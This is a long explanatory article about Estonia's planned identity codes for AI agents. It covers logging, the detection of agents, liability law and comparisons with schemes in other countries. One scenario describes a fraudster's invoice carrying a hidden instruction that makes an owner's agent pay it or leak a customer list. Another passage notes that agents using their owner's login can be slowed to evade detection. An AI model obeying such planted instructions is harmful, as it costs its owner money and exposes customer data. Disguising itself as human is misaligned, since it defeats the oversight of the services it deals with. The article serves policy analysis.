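People can already see some of what the state does with their data. The Data Tracker has been available on eesti.ee since 2017, and in the eesti.ee app since late 2025, as Daily Baltic reports. Mari logs in and chooses what to search for. The tracker then uses her personal code to query the databases that have joined it, and shows the log entries in one place. She can see who looked at her data, when and why.

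Sepp and colleagues explain the rules for the planned expansion to about 300 databases in the July draft, which the government may have changed before approving the bill in November:

- Every database connected to X-tee must join, unless it holds no Estonian personal codes or serves only an international treaty.
- The authority that asked for the data must supply the log entry, because it knows why it asked.
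- Secret queries, such as those in a criminal investigation, appear once the reason for secrecy has ended.
- Entries normally stay available for three years, which matches the time limit for claiming damages from the state.

The July draft also amended laws on court procedure, so it needed 51 votes, a majority of all 101 members of the Riigikogu. If the November bill still contains those amendments, it too will need 51 votes, however many members are present.

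The tracker covers only queries between databases. If Mari's agent just reads her declaration in the tax board's portal, there would probably be no entry. If the portal fetches her address from the Population Register while the agent is using it, the entry would show the tax board, not her agent.

A company's direct access to personal data could be more visible than access by its agent. Under the July draft, a state database that releases personal data to a private company has to supply the log entry itself. If Mari agreed to let a bookkeeping company receive her data directly from the state, she would be able to see the transfer, but she would not be able to see the company's agent reading the same data through her account.

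An official might also use an AI agent to go through files. The tracker would then show the official's agency, and perhaps the official, but not whether a person or a program had opened Mari's file. The agent code would not help, because in the first stage only individuals could register, and the official is acting for the agency.

Adding agent codes to the tracker would require changing the law. The July draft lists names and personal codes as the personal data the tracker may process, and Sepp and colleagues say this list has to be in the act itself. The tracker bill and the agent code bill both amend the Public Information Act, so the government could coordinate them. In July, Sepp and colleagues wrote that their draft was not connected with any other bill in progress, but the agent code draft only went out for comment in the autumn.

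The change would be worth making because a page listing her agents' actions would let Mari notice a request from an agent she stopped using in April, or a change to her declaration that she never asked for. The tracker could collect the entries from each service when she opened the page, without a new central database. The list would still be incomplete, because her bank's log of payments would remain at the bank.

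### Agents without a code

These checks and records work only for agents that identify themselves. An agent code with a valid signature is good evidence that software acted. But an agent using its owner's login looks like the owner to the service, so a missing code is no evidence that a person acted.

Under the narrower plan, many agents would have no code because companies could not register theirs. Others would have none because their owners had not heard of it or did not want the tax board to know they used an agent. If agents drafted 1,000 declarations and only 200 carried a code, the board would count the other 800 as the work of people. It might also overestimate how reliable agents are, since careful users are probably more likely to register and their agents' declarations may contain fewer mistakes than the other 800.

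Services can try to detect agents from their behaviour. An agent may fill in a form in two seconds, click the exact centre of every button, or connect from a data centre instead of a home. These signs are unreliable because an agent can work in the user's own browser and over their connection, and its maker can slow it down. People who use password managers or screen readers can also look like software. It is unclear how well any Estonian service can tell agents from people.

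Even a good detector would make many mistakes if most users were human. Suppose, with invented figures, that a service has a million logins in a month and agents take control of 10,000 of them. A detector that catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people would flag 9,000 agents and 9,900 people. The service could reasonably ask everyone flagged for a PIN again, but it could not reasonably lock their accounts.

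The government could easily write a ban on agents using a person's login, but it would be hard to enforce. The eID's terms already forbid people to give away their card or PINs, but someone who logs in and then lets an agent use the browser has given away neither. The ban could be extended to cover this, but without a reliable way to detect agents, it would mostly affect people who admit to using one.

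Making registration worth the trouble is more promising. The tax board could offer registered agents a direct connection, so they wouldn't have to click through web pages designed for people, where they fail whenever a button moves. Mari would not have to log in each time, and her agent could not go beyond its mandate. But the board would have to make sure that declarations with an agent code didn't lead to more audits or slower refunds, or users would have a good reason to go back to the borrowed login.

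AI companies could also build the code into their products, so that an agent presents it automatically whenever it opens an Estonian public service. This would reach people who would never think to use the code themselves. But most of these companies are foreign and may see little reason to adapt a product for such a small country.

The remaining option is for a service to ask for the signing PIN before any step that is hard to undo, whoever seems to be using the account, so it does not need to recognise the agent. If Mari has let an unregistered agent into her browser but kept her PINs to herself, the agent could still read everything and change her draft, but not submit the declaration or redirect her refund. The extra check would take every taxpayer a few more seconds, including those who have never used an agent.

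## Who answers for what an agent does

If Mari's agent buys the wrong thing or sends money to a fraudster, somebody has to bear the loss. Some of the June coverage gave the impression that the agent itself would have legal status. Bloomberg's headline was "Estonia to grant AI bots legal rights with personal ID numbers", and Tiit Riisalo, a former economy minister, wrote of the world's first official "non-human member of society".

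Ilves replied that Estonia was "not (now) aiming to grant agents new rights or legal personhood". The "now" leaves open the possibility of doing so later. Vahtras has also denied that the codes would give agents an identity of their own.

### Identifier, legal capacity and liability

The headline conflates identifiers, legal capacity and liability, which Estonian law treats separately. An identifier only distinguishes one person or thing from others. Legal capacity covers two separate abilities, which are having rights and obligations, such as owning a house or owing a debt, and entering into binding transactions without anyone's help. Liability is the duty to compensate for a loss.

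| | Official number | Can own things | Can make contracts | Who pays for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An adult | Personal code | Yes | Yes | The adult |
| A child of five | Personal code | Yes | Hardly any | Usually the parents |
| A company | Registry code | Yes | Yes, through its board | The company |
| A car | Registration number | No | No | Usually its keeper |

An agent with an identity code would be most like a car with a number plate. The plate helps the police find the car's keeper but gives the car no rights.

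Stan compared the codes with e-Residency, the programme that gives foreigners an Estonian digital identity, and wrote that the codes would fix a gap, since an agent can't legally authenticate, sign or take responsibility. The comparison is misleading because people could already own property and sign contracts before they became e-residents, whereas software still can't do either after it gets a code.

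A legislature could go further and give AI agents legal capacity, as the law already does for companies. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* defends a halfway position in which the law imposes duties on AI agents even if they have no rights, so that an agent could itself break the law. Almost a decade ago, Estonia considered giving software limited legal capacity.

### The kratt law

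In Estonian folklore, a kratt is a servant that its master builds from household junk and brings to life to fetch and steal. Estonians borrowed the word for AI, and in 2017 "kratt law" became the nickname for a possible law on the legal status of intelligent machines.

The debate grew out of a narrower project on self-driving cars. Pihlakas (2018), in *Vastutuse omistamise tehnoloogiate teemaga seonduvad väljavõtted “kratiseaduse” raportist*, published excerpts, a few of them slightly reworded, from the project's October 2017 report. It set out four options:

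- A robot whose owner entered it in a register would become a "robot-agent" with limited legal capacity, neither a person nor a thing.
- The robot would remain a thing, but its owner could agree to transactions through it.
- The robot would have neither power, and a separate robotics act would set out the duties and liability of its maker and keeper.
- Parliament would change only the rules on motor vehicles.

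The first option resembles the present plan. The report proposed a register, searchable in real time, of what each robot-agent was allowed to do. One possible limit was a "pocket money rule", modelled on the law for children, which would let the robot spend a fixed sum as it chose. Mari's €500 limit works similarly.

Even under this option, people would remain liable. The report found no reason to treat a robot as capable of wrongdoing in the foreseeable future, since the law would recognise its acts only in the interests of its keeper.

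The debate ended without a kratt law. In May 2019 a government expert group concluded that Estonia didn't need to change the foundations of its legal system, because AI was a tool and its acts were legally those of whoever used it. The Ministry of Justice proposed rules for risky uses of algorithms in 2020, but by then the EU was preparing its own AI legislation. The agent code brings back the 2017 idea of a register, but without giving agents legal capacity.

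### Representative or tool

Estonia's General Part of the Civil Code Act has detailed rules on acting for someone else. If Mari authorises an employee to buy timber, and the employee buys it in her name, the contract binds Mari. If the employee buys a van in her name instead, that contract normally doesn't bind her unless she approves it afterwards. But if Mari knowingly lets the employee go on buying vans, and the seller reasonably concludes that she has given permission, the law treats her as having given it.

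An employee who exceeds their authority may have to compensate the seller. The rules fit software worst here, because a representative has to be a person, and an AI agent has no money and can't be sued. Even if a court applied the rules by analogy, the seller would lose the contract with Mari and have nobody to claim compensation from.

The other approach, which the 2019 expert group favoured, treats the agent as a tool. An order the agent places is then Mari's own, much as if she had filled in the form herself. If the agent orders the wrong thing, Mari has made a mistake. Estonian law lets people cancel a contract over a serious mistake only in limited circumstances, mainly where the other side caused the mistake, shared it or should have noticed it.

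An order within the mandate binds Mari under both approaches. If the order is outside the mandate, the contract is not binding by default when the agent is treated as a representative, but when the agent is treated as a tool, the mistaken contract is binding unless Mari can cancel it. The second of the 2017 options would have settled this by statute. It is unclear which approach an Estonian court would take today.

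### Claims against the developer

Mari may also have a claim against the company that made or sold the agent, most obviously under her contract with it. But the company writes the terms and will probably use them to limit its liability.

Product liability doesn't depend on a contract. Under the current rules in Estonia's Law of Obligations Act, a producer is liable for harm caused by a defective product even if it wasn't careless. Estonia already counts computer software as a product. But according to Pihlakas's excerpts, the injured person has to prove the harm, the defect and the causal link between them, which is hard with complicated technology.

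The EU's revised product liability directive, adopted in 2024, makes it easier to hold companies liable for defective AI systems. It covers AI and software that runs online, and it lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link where the technology makes proof excessively difficult. A company remains responsible for defects caused by updates it controls.

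Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. It is unclear whether the Riigikogu has passed the Estonian version. If Estonia is late, people suing a private company will mostly have to rely on the old rules, because a directive doesn't by itself impose obligations on private parties.

Neither version would help with most mistakes by an agent like Mari's. The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, such as the only copy of a family's photographs. It excludes purely financial losses, such as an overpriced order or a payment to the wrong account, and damage to property that people use only for their work.

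A second EU law might have filled part of this gap. The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 to help people who claim that someone's carelessness with AI harmed them. It would have made it easier to get evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that the carelessness caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and did so that October. National governments can still act alone. Italy's cabinet gave preliminary approval on 10 June 2026 to two draft decrees that address liability for damage caused by agents, according to Legal 500, a guide to the legal profession.

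Under data protection law, whoever decides why and how to use personal data is the controller, and a company that handles the data on the controller's instructions is a processor. Mari is the controller of her customers' details because she uses them for business. The company that runs her agent is normally her processor, but if it also trains its models on the invoices for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use. The agent is neither a controller nor a processor, whether or not it has a code. A customer whose details leak can claim compensation from Mari if she broke the rules, and from the company if it broke its own obligations or ignored her instructions.

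### What the bill provides

In the headline of her September article, Vahtras called for a way to "bridge the accountability gap". Press accounts of the bill mention no rule on who pays for an agent's mistakes. The link between a code and its owner would help an injured party find the owner, but it doesn't establish that the owner owes anything.

The government appears to intend to leave liability alone, since the bill amends the Public Information Act, while the rules on contracts and compensation are in other acts. Teige remarks that the proposal raises the harder question of who authorised an action. The agent code can't show this without a mandate. RIA includes "defining responsibilities" in the aims of Reason Reserve, but a technical project can only decide who checks what and can't create a right to compensation.

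Courts would therefore have to apply the existing law, and the result would depend a good deal on what went wrong.

### A bad purchase within the mandate

Suppose Mari lets her agent spend up to €500 per order on supplies. She asks for clear varnish, and the agent buys €420 of boat varnish, which is useless for her chairs. The shop delivered what the agent ordered.

Mari would probably bear the loss. The order was within the mandate, so it binds her whether the agent is a representative or a tool, and the shop had no reason to notice a mistake. Consumers usually have 14 days to return varnish they bought online, but Mari bought hers for her business. Even consumers don't have this right for flights, Vahtras's example of what people buy through agents.

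She could claim from the agent's provider if the agent fell short of the contract. She would have to show that the fault lay in the software and not in her request for "clear varnish", which was rather vague.

In this case the code would mostly help the shop. If the shop had proof that the order came from Mari's registered agent, and a mandate covered the order, she couldn't plausibly deny that it was hers. Neither the proof nor the mandate would show why the agent chose that varnish.

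### A service that lets the agent exceed its mandate

Next, the agent orders a saw for €740 from an online shop, and the shop accepts the order without checking the limit. If the agent counts as a representative, Mari can refuse the saw. If it counts as a tool, she has to pay unless the shop should have noticed the mistake.

This would be much easier to decide if the shop could look up the mandate. If the shop could see a €500 limit and overlooked it, Mari would have a good argument under either approach, because the shop should have noticed. But if only authorities can query the register, as Daily Baltic's summary suggests, the shop has done nothing wrong by not checking, and Mari could well bear the loss.

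Mari's position is stronger against her bank. Suppose her mandate lets the agent prepare payments but not send them, and the bank's software sends one anyway. EU payment rules require the customer's consent, and a bank that makes a payment without it normally has to refund the money. The bank would probably bear the loss, though it may be able to recover the money from the recipient. Mari's best evidence would be the code, the mandate and the bank's log.

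Responsibility is hard to assign when the bank accepts a payment minutes after Mari withdraws the agent's mandate, having last checked the mandate when the agent logged in. Mari and the bank each have a record that supports them. A statute or contract could set how soon a withdrawal binds a service. Otherwise, a court would have to decide what the bank should have known.

If the tax board accepts a declaration from an agent that is only allowed to draft them, Mari can correct it. Tax she owed anyway isn't a loss, so she may have lost little beyond interest and the cost of an accountant. She would claim these from the state, under separate rules on the liability of public authorities.

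### An outsider who misleads the agent

By now Mari lets the agent pay bills under €500 without asking her. A fraudster sends an invoice for €480 with a hidden instruction, and the agent pays it. The fraudster owes her the money, but she is unlikely to find them.

Mari would probably bear the loss. The agent was hers and the payment was within its mandate, so the bank could say she had consented in advance. She could argue that the provider failed to take reasonable precautions against a well-known kind of attack. The provider would reply that no complete protection exists, and a court would have to decide how much protection a customer could expect.

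The outcome might be quite different if the fraudster had stolen the agent's key and sent the payment directly, because Mari wouldn't have consented to that payment in any form. If courts treated the key like a bank card and its PIN, the bank would have to refund her, minus up to €50, unless she had been grossly careless. Her contract as a business customer could give her less protection.

So Mari might bear the €480 loss if the fraudster fooled the agent, and the bank might bear it if the fraudster impersonated the agent. But the bank could receive the same request in both cases, with the same agent code and a valid signature. Only the provider's records might show which happened.

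If the hidden instruction had made the agent send out Mari's customer list, she would normally also have to report the leak, as data controller, to the Data Protection Inspectorate within 72 hours of learning of it, unless it was unlikely to put anyone at risk. The code wouldn't help her notice the leak in time.

### An update that changes the agent

Mari's agent compares three suppliers before each order until March, when the provider switches to a new model. The agent then starts taking the first offer it finds, and Mari overpays by €200 before she notices.

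Every order was within the mandate, so the suppliers can keep their money, and Mari would have to seek any compensation from the provider. As a business customer, she has only the rights her contract gives her. EU rules on digital services give consumers more protection. A provider may change a consumer's service beyond what is needed to keep it working properly only if the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it. If the change leaves the consumer noticeably worse off, they can usually end the contract.

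The agent code would stay the same after the update. It would prove that all the orders came from Mari's agent, but it wouldn't show that the agent had changed, which she needs to know. She would need the provider to tell her which model handled each order. If a different company developed the model and she has no contract with it, she might also need the provider to tell her what that company changed.

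She also wouldn't find it worth suing over €200. If the update cost 1,000 users €200 each, they would lose €200,000 in total, and possibly none of them would sue.

### Who should bear the risk

In the first, third and fourth cases the owner bears most of the loss, and arguably should. Mari chose the agent, set its limits and benefits from its work. The varnish shop did none of this and can't be expected to investigate how her software works. Owners who know they will have to pay also have a reason to set narrow mandates and read what they approve.

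Somebody has to be accountable for what an agent does and unable to pass the blame on. A presentation on the website of the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, illustrates the alternative with a row of people who each apologise that they only trained the model, built the tool, bought it or work there. It calls legal capacity for agents impractical and premature, and favours making existing persons unquestionably accountable for them. The Estonian plan clearly takes the same approach.

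The 2017 report made a similar argument about cars. According to Pihlakas's excerpts, the keeper uses the car for their own purposes, so the risks of automation are part of the keeper's risk, even when the keeper isn't at fault. But the report relied on compulsory motor insurance to make this acceptable, since insurance compensates injured pedestrians and keeps a software error from ruining any single driver. Nobody has reported an insurance requirement in the agent plan, and someone who authorises an agent to spend €500 a week may not realise they are taking on an insurable risk.

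The objection is that the owner has the least control over the most important causes. Mari can't inspect the model, test an update in advance or train it to resist hidden instructions. The developer can do all three and spread the cost over its customers. If the provider in the last example could have saved users €200,000 by spending €50,000 on better testing, the testing would have been well worth doing, but a provider that bears none of the loss has much less reason to do it.

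Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in the law on liability for agents, especially the liability of AI model developers. The agent code could worsen the imbalance between owners and developers in practice, because it would make it easier to find and sue the owner but no easier for the owner to sue the developer. Starting with individuals adds to the problem, since a large company could negotiate its contract with a provider, while Mari can only accept the terms or go elsewhere.

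I would be wrong to treat these as rival answers, though, because they concern different relationships.

The owner can be liable to the shop, and the provider to the owner, much as an employer pays for an employee's mistake and may recover some of the money afterwards. Outsiders would deal with one person, and the company that released a bad update would still bear its cost.

For that, owners need a claim worth bringing. Estonia could require providers that want to connect to its public services to keep records of model changes and hand them over in a dispute. It could also stop these providers from excluding liability for faults that only they can prevent. Nair (2026) reports in *Warner Drops the AI AGENT Act* that a draft bill in the US Congress would impose duties like those of a trustee on companies whose agents act for users. Such a duty would give Mari a much better argument about the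 update, because a provider that must act in her interest can't easily defend an agent that stopped comparing prices.

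## Whether Estonia is first, and how its approach compares

Michal said Estonia would be first only if it acted quickly, but some of the June coverage gave that condition little weight. Global Government Forum described the plan as "thought to be a world first". Digital Watch titled its article *Estonia proposes world-first digital IDs for AI agents*, though the text says only that Estonia could become the first.

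To be first in the full sense, a country would need an identity that a state issues or recognises, that belongs to AI agents, that has a basis in law, and that people use. In early December 2026, Estonia did not fully meet any of these conditions. It had a plan for a state register but no codes. The cabinet had approved a bill, but there was no report that parliament had passed it.

It is harder to judge whether the code belongs to agents, because the government no longer describes it as an identity for them. Even if the code worked, it would mark what an agent does and identify the agent's owner, so it would only loosely count as belonging to the agent.

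### China's identity codes

China moved faster than Estonia. Its GB/Z 185-2026 series contains seven national standards for connecting AI agents, and the second covers identity codes. PlusStd's catalogue entry, *GB/Z 185.2-2026* (2026), dates that standard to 22 May, 26 days before the Eesti.ai board met. On 23 July the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, citing the state broadcaster CCTV, reported in *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) that a ceremony in Beijing had marked the issue of the first codes, more than 2,000 of them, for agents in key industries. It is unclear which body issued them.

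China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, in *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), explains how a registration provider should verify an agent, open an account for it, allocate a code and issue credentials. The provider can later suspend, reactivate or revoke the identity. Two agents must check each other's identity before they work together. The Chinese design therefore includes the credential that Cybernetica wanted in the Estonian draft.

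Each Chinese code belongs to exactly one agent, so China will have to decide what happens to the code when an agent switches models or copies itself. Estonia can avoid this question if its code identifies the owner.

China clearly meets two of the four conditions, since the standards come from the state and the codes are for agents. It partly meets the condition on use. Securities Times reported in June that more than 50 companies were running pilots (*智能体互联“国标”发布 将统一身份认证、全程追溯*, 2026). But although a ceremony shows that somebody issued the codes, it doesn't show that any service refuses an agent without one.

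The legal basis is the weakest part. The standards are guidance that companies are free to ignore. The policy framework that three Chinese agencies issued in May, described in Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026), is also guidance. Zhu Meina, an official at the state standards body, said the body would later make the identity-code standards mandatory. This will happen after pilots have produced enough feedback, according to *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026), an update from SESEC, a European standards office in China. Mandatory national standards bind companies under Chinese law, so China could meet this condition too without passing a statute on agents.

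If "official" means that the identity is backed by a state and has been issued, China was ahead of Estonia about five weeks after Michal spoke. His claim was defensible in June because it was conditional and the first Chinese codes came later. The government would now have to narrow the claim to repeat it fairly.

The Chinese standards mainly help companies' agents find and work with one another, while Estonia wants a private person's software to deal with the tax board. Estonia could still become the first country whose parliament gives individuals a code for that purpose. This narrower claim would describe the plan better than the June headline did.

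Yicai makes a similar claim for China, describing the series as the world's first systematic set of standards for connecting agents. That may be true, but it depends heavily on what counts as "systematic".

The Chinese work also started well before the summer. Ma writes in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* that a first group of organisations, including Huawei, Tsinghua University and China Telecom, won approval to pilot the protocol in December 2025. Ma counts eight documents in the series, while the ministry and the standards body count seven.

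In October the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, opened a second Chinese system to applicants. It is a trial identity network for agents, with centres in Beijing, Xiamen and elsewhere. The network registers identifiers, checks identities and helps agents find each other, Securities Times reported in *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入* (2026). It is unclear whether the network uses the codes from the national standards. If it doesn't, a Chinese company may have to register the same agent twice.

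Robots are a related case. The Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* describes giving every humanoid robot a 29-character code that starts with the country, manufacturer and model. If one model keeps dropping things, an investigator can use the codes to find all the other robots of that model. Estonia's code doesn't allow this, because it does not identify the machine itself. Robots are also much easier to number than agents, which can be copied in a second.

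### Singapore, the Gulf and India

Singapore's government technology agency is building a register of the AI agents that public officers use. GovInsider's *Singapore gears up to scale public sector's use of AI agents* reports that the register will track who owns each agent and what it does, and that the agency is preparing to give agents to around 150,000 officers. The register is part of a set of tools that also blocks agents from deleting files or emailing outsiders.

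The state runs this register and it is for agents, so it meets the first two conditions. But it is a workplace system, and GovInsider mentions no law behind it. The agency was testing the tools with some officers before a wider release later in 2026. Singapore and Estonia have in effect started with different groups. Singapore's register is for officers' agents and doesn't cover residents' agents, while Estonia would not give officials' agents a code in the first stage.

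Singapore also has a national framework for AI agents that act with some independence. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), presents it as guidance for organisations. The framework recommends limits on what agents can access and points at which a human must give approval, but it does not create an identity for agents.

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious target for using agents. Webindia123's *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (2026) reports a plan to move half of government operations, services and tasks to agents within two years. Meeting that target would not by itself give any agent an official identity.

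India's best-known effort is in payments. In October 2025, the operator of its national instant-payment system began a pilot with OpenAI and the payments company Razorpay that lets people buy things through ChatGPT. Users authorise the spending in advance. This is close to the limits in Mari's mandate, but it establishes only permission to pay within one payment system.

It is unclear whether another EU country has a national plan like Estonia's. But EU countries share a law on electronic identity, which matters more for Estonian agents abroad.

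### The idea before June 2026

In June 2024, two years before the Eesti.ai board's announcement, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* that each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session with a particular model, should have an ID. They compare this to aircraft IDs, which identify a single Boeing 747 and also lead to information about other 747s.

"IDs for AI Systems" proposes IDs to address three problems. A user may not be able to tell whether a system has a safety certificate, an investigator may not know whom to investigate after an incident, and people may not know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. The paper suggests that IDs are most worthwhile where a system can do a lot of harm, for example by moving money or contacting people.

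Suppose Mari's agent starts preparing a payment every second at three in the morning. The Estonian code would lead the bank to Mari, who is asleep. An ID of the kind Chan and colleagues describe could lead it to the company running the software, which might have someone on duty. If a thousand other agents were doing the same thing, the IDs would also show that they all used the same model.

The drawback is a huge number of short-lived IDs. Nobody would enter each chat session in a government register, so Chan and colleagues explore how the companies that run AI systems could issue the IDs. A bank would then have to trust the information the company attaches to them. The two approaches fit together quite well, with one number for the responsible person and another for the running software. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab lists Chan as a co-author of the later proposal by South and colleagues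 for tokens that bind a user to an agent.

The Brussels think tank CEPS made the policy case for agent identities in April 2026. Its paper *AI agents cannot be governed without their own digital identity* argues that rules are not enough, because someone must first be able to establish which agent acted. CEPS wants the EU to give agents cryptographic identities and build secure protocols for their dealings with people. It also wants ways to certify the real-world context of an event, so that fake recordings and impersonators are easier to detect.

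CEPS would identify the agent itself and treats it as an "accountable" actor. It doesn't settle whether "the agent" means a model, a product or a single running copy, or who would issue the identity. These questions make the Chinese scheme hard, and Estonia mostly avoids them.

Bucci and colleagues doubt that identifying the agent itself is very useful. If a driver runs into the back of your car at a traffic light, they argue, you want to know who was driving rather than the car's serial number. A malicious user can also abandon an agent once people recognise it and start another that behaves the same way. On this view, Estonia was right to attach the code to the owner. The objection is weaker for faults that many agents share, because identifying the agents could help trace those affected, as serial numbers help car makers recall cars with bad brakes.

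### A central number and its alternatives

Estonia's design depends on a register that services can consult. The main alternatives put more of the evidence in the hands of the user, the agent or a private company:

| Design | Who issues it | What it names | Who can verify it | How it ends | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian agent code (planned) | The state | A person's software, and through it the person | Authorities, through the register | Details not yet public | The same number everywhere, and the owner to anyone with access |
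| Credential in the EU wallet | A public body or a certified provider | A person or organisation | Services the user shows it to | The issuer revokes it | Only the details the user agrees to share |
| Decentralised identifier | Its owner | A person, firm or agent | Anyone who can fetch the public key | The owner deactivates it | Nothing about the owner unless a credential adds it |
| Payment-network registry | A company such as Visa | An approved agent | Shops and banks that use the network | The network removes the agent | The agent to the shop, and the purchases to the network |

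Each member state must offer an EU Digital Identity Wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet's main advantage is that a user can prove one fact about themselves without revealing others. For example, Mari could show a shop that she is over 18 without revealing her name or personal code.

The wallet is for people and organisations, and it assumes that the user is there to approve each disclosure, which may not be true when an agent works at night. Mari could use her wallet once, to prove who she is when she sets up the agent, and then give the agent a narrower credential of its own. The wallet would then serve the same purpose as the eID in the Estonian design.

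A decentralised identifier is a string of characters that leads to a document with one or more public keys. The owner can create it without asking any authority. This makes it useful where no common register exists. Kalyanasundaram recommends it for agents that cross from one organisation to another, and the check would go roughly like this:

1. Mari's agent sends a foreign timber yard its identifier and a signed credential: "may order timber for Mari, up to €500".
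2. The yard fetches the agent's public key and has the agent sign a random value.
3. The yard fetches the issuer's public key and checks the signature on the credential.
4. If both signatures are good and the credential is still valid, the yard accepts the order.

No Estonian database is involved in this. The yard still has to decide whether it trusts the issuer, because a fraudster can quickly create a thousand identifiers. Checking the signature confirms that a particular key signed the credential, but not that the signer had any right to speak for Mari.

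Bucci and colleagues go further and argue that a service often doesn't need to know which agent is making a request, and can instead ask for proof that someone entitled to authorise the request did so. Mari must know which agent she authorised, and that agent must be able to identify the sub-agents it used, but the timber yard doesn't need a globally recognised name for the agent. Asking for proof of authorisation protects privacy better than giving each agent one permanent number. It would suit the tax board less well, because the board has to know whose declaration it is changing.

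A community group at the W3C, the main standards body for the web, is working on an open identity and authorisation model for agents in different domains. Companies are already developing their own methods. Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents that began at Google, uses "agent cards", files in which an organisation describes its agent and explains how to authenticate to it. Kalyanasundaram notes that the protocol now includes signatures for the cards, because without one a malicious agent could claim abilities it doesn't have.

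Payment companies have the strongest position in shopping because shops already trust them to confirm whether they will be paid. In October 2025 Visa introduced a protocol in which an approved agent signs its requests to a shop, and the shop checks the signature with a key that Visa publishes. Mastercard also registers agents and gives each one a token to use in place of the card number. But under these systems a private company decides which agents may take part, and a developer it rejects may have nobody to appeal to.

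### What would happen at the border

Suppose Mari takes a two-month job in Turku and wants her agent to handle the paperwork with the Finnish tax authority. Mari herself could log in with her Estonian ID card. EU law requires public bodies to accept another member state's registered eID in their online services if its assurance level is high enough.

That duty would not cover her agent code, so a Finnish agency could ignore the code. The law defines electronic identification for people and organisations, including a person who represents someone else, and has no category for software. The duty also applies only to credentials that a country has registered with the EU, and the code is just an identifier.

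To accept it, the agency would need access to the Estonian register to find the owner, and to Mari's mandate to learn what the agent may do. It would then have to match her to its own records, which use Finnish personal codes. Connecting the systems is the easy part, since Finland also uses X-Road and the two countries linked their data exchange layers in 2018. They would still need an agreement and a legal basis for sharing the data.

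The 2024 revision of the EU law may offer another way. It lets public bodies and certified companies issue electronic attestations, which are signed statements about an "attribute", and other member states must recognise them. The law defines an attribute broadly enough to include a right or permission that belongs to an object, and its list of important attributes includes powers to represent a person or company. Estonia could try to issue an attestation that a particular key may file a form for Mari. Finland would have to accept it as a genuine Estonian attestation, but probably wouldn't have to let software file the form. Only a change in EU law, such as CEPS wants, or an agreement between the two countries would settle whether it must.

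An American shop has even less reason to look at the code. No law requires it to, and without access to the register, it couldn't check the number if Mari's agent typed it into an order form. The shop would want to know whether the payment is good and perhaps which company runs the agent. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, alleging among other things that Perplexity's shopping agent did not identify itself as an agent. An Estonian code would identify Mari, whom Amazon already knows from her account.

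So the flight that Vahtras used as an example would most likely go through a card network's system, whatever parliament does with the bill.

### NIST

The US has no comparable plan for a national register. In February 2026, its standards body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced an initiative on standards for AI agents that covers identity. That month, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how organisations could identify agents and control what they may do. The centre proposed to demonstrate this with existing technology, including OAuth and OpenID Connect, the login standards that South and colleagues also build on.

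The concept paper focuses on agents inside organisations, where an employer knows its staff and controls its own systems. It is much less useful to a tax board that receives requests from strangers' software. NIST's guidance is also voluntary for private companies, but it can still be very influential because large software companies tend to build what American government customers ask for and sell the same products in Europe. It is unclear how far the demonstration project had got by December.

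### Setting a standard or being overtaken

Digital Watch suggests that a successful Estonian scheme could serve as an early model for other countries. X-Road, which Estonia started to use in 2001, is a good precedent. Finland could inspect a working system, which is more persuasive than a proposal, and later adopted it. Since 2017 the two countries have developed X-Road through a joint institute.

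There is also room for a new standard, since SESEC reports that no international consensus exists on how to manage agents' identities. Estonia, with 1.4 million people, can test a scheme on a few thousand users and correct it. That experience would give it something to contribute when the EU starts to write common rules.

The case against is that others with far more users are also trying to fill the gap. SESEC thinks China will very likely develop its protocols at home and then propose them to international standards bodies such as ISO and the ITU. According to Yicai, the standards are already out in English, with Russian and Arabic versions to follow. If the codes become mandatory in China, every company that wants to sell agents there will have to support them. An AI company choosing which identity systems to support would probably put China's, the card networks' and the EU's well ahead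 of Estonia's.

Different national formats for agent numbers also don't work well together. If each of the 27 EU members made its own, developers would have to connect to 27 registers, and most would skip the small ones. Few products would then use Estonia's register, and Estonia might have to rebuild it a few years later to fit an EU rule.

Estonia was in a similar position when it introduced its ID card in 2002, twelve years before the EU adopted its regulation on electronic identity. The card survived because the EU chose to recognise national systems rather than replace them. There is no guarantee that the same will happen with agents, but the card suggests that an early national system can last if it meets the security level that others later require. If Estonia gave agents a code without a credential, it would have nothing to submit for recognition.

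The risk depends on which parts Estonia builds for itself. A register that connects a code to its owner is fairly cheap and mostly useful within Estonia, so a foreign standard would do it little harm. Mandates and logs would also remain useful, since any system needs a record of what an agent may do and what it did. Estonia would do much better to adopt common standards than to invent its own for the credentials and for the messages between agents and services, because foreign software has to support both.

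China has issued guidance, is running pilots and plans to make the rules binding afterwards. Estonia's government wants the law first and an assessment later, while RIA's own pilot runs until 2028. Estonia's order is manageable if the Act contains only the register and the legal status of the code, because the ministry could then change the technical details by regulation when an international standard arrives, without another vote in parliament.
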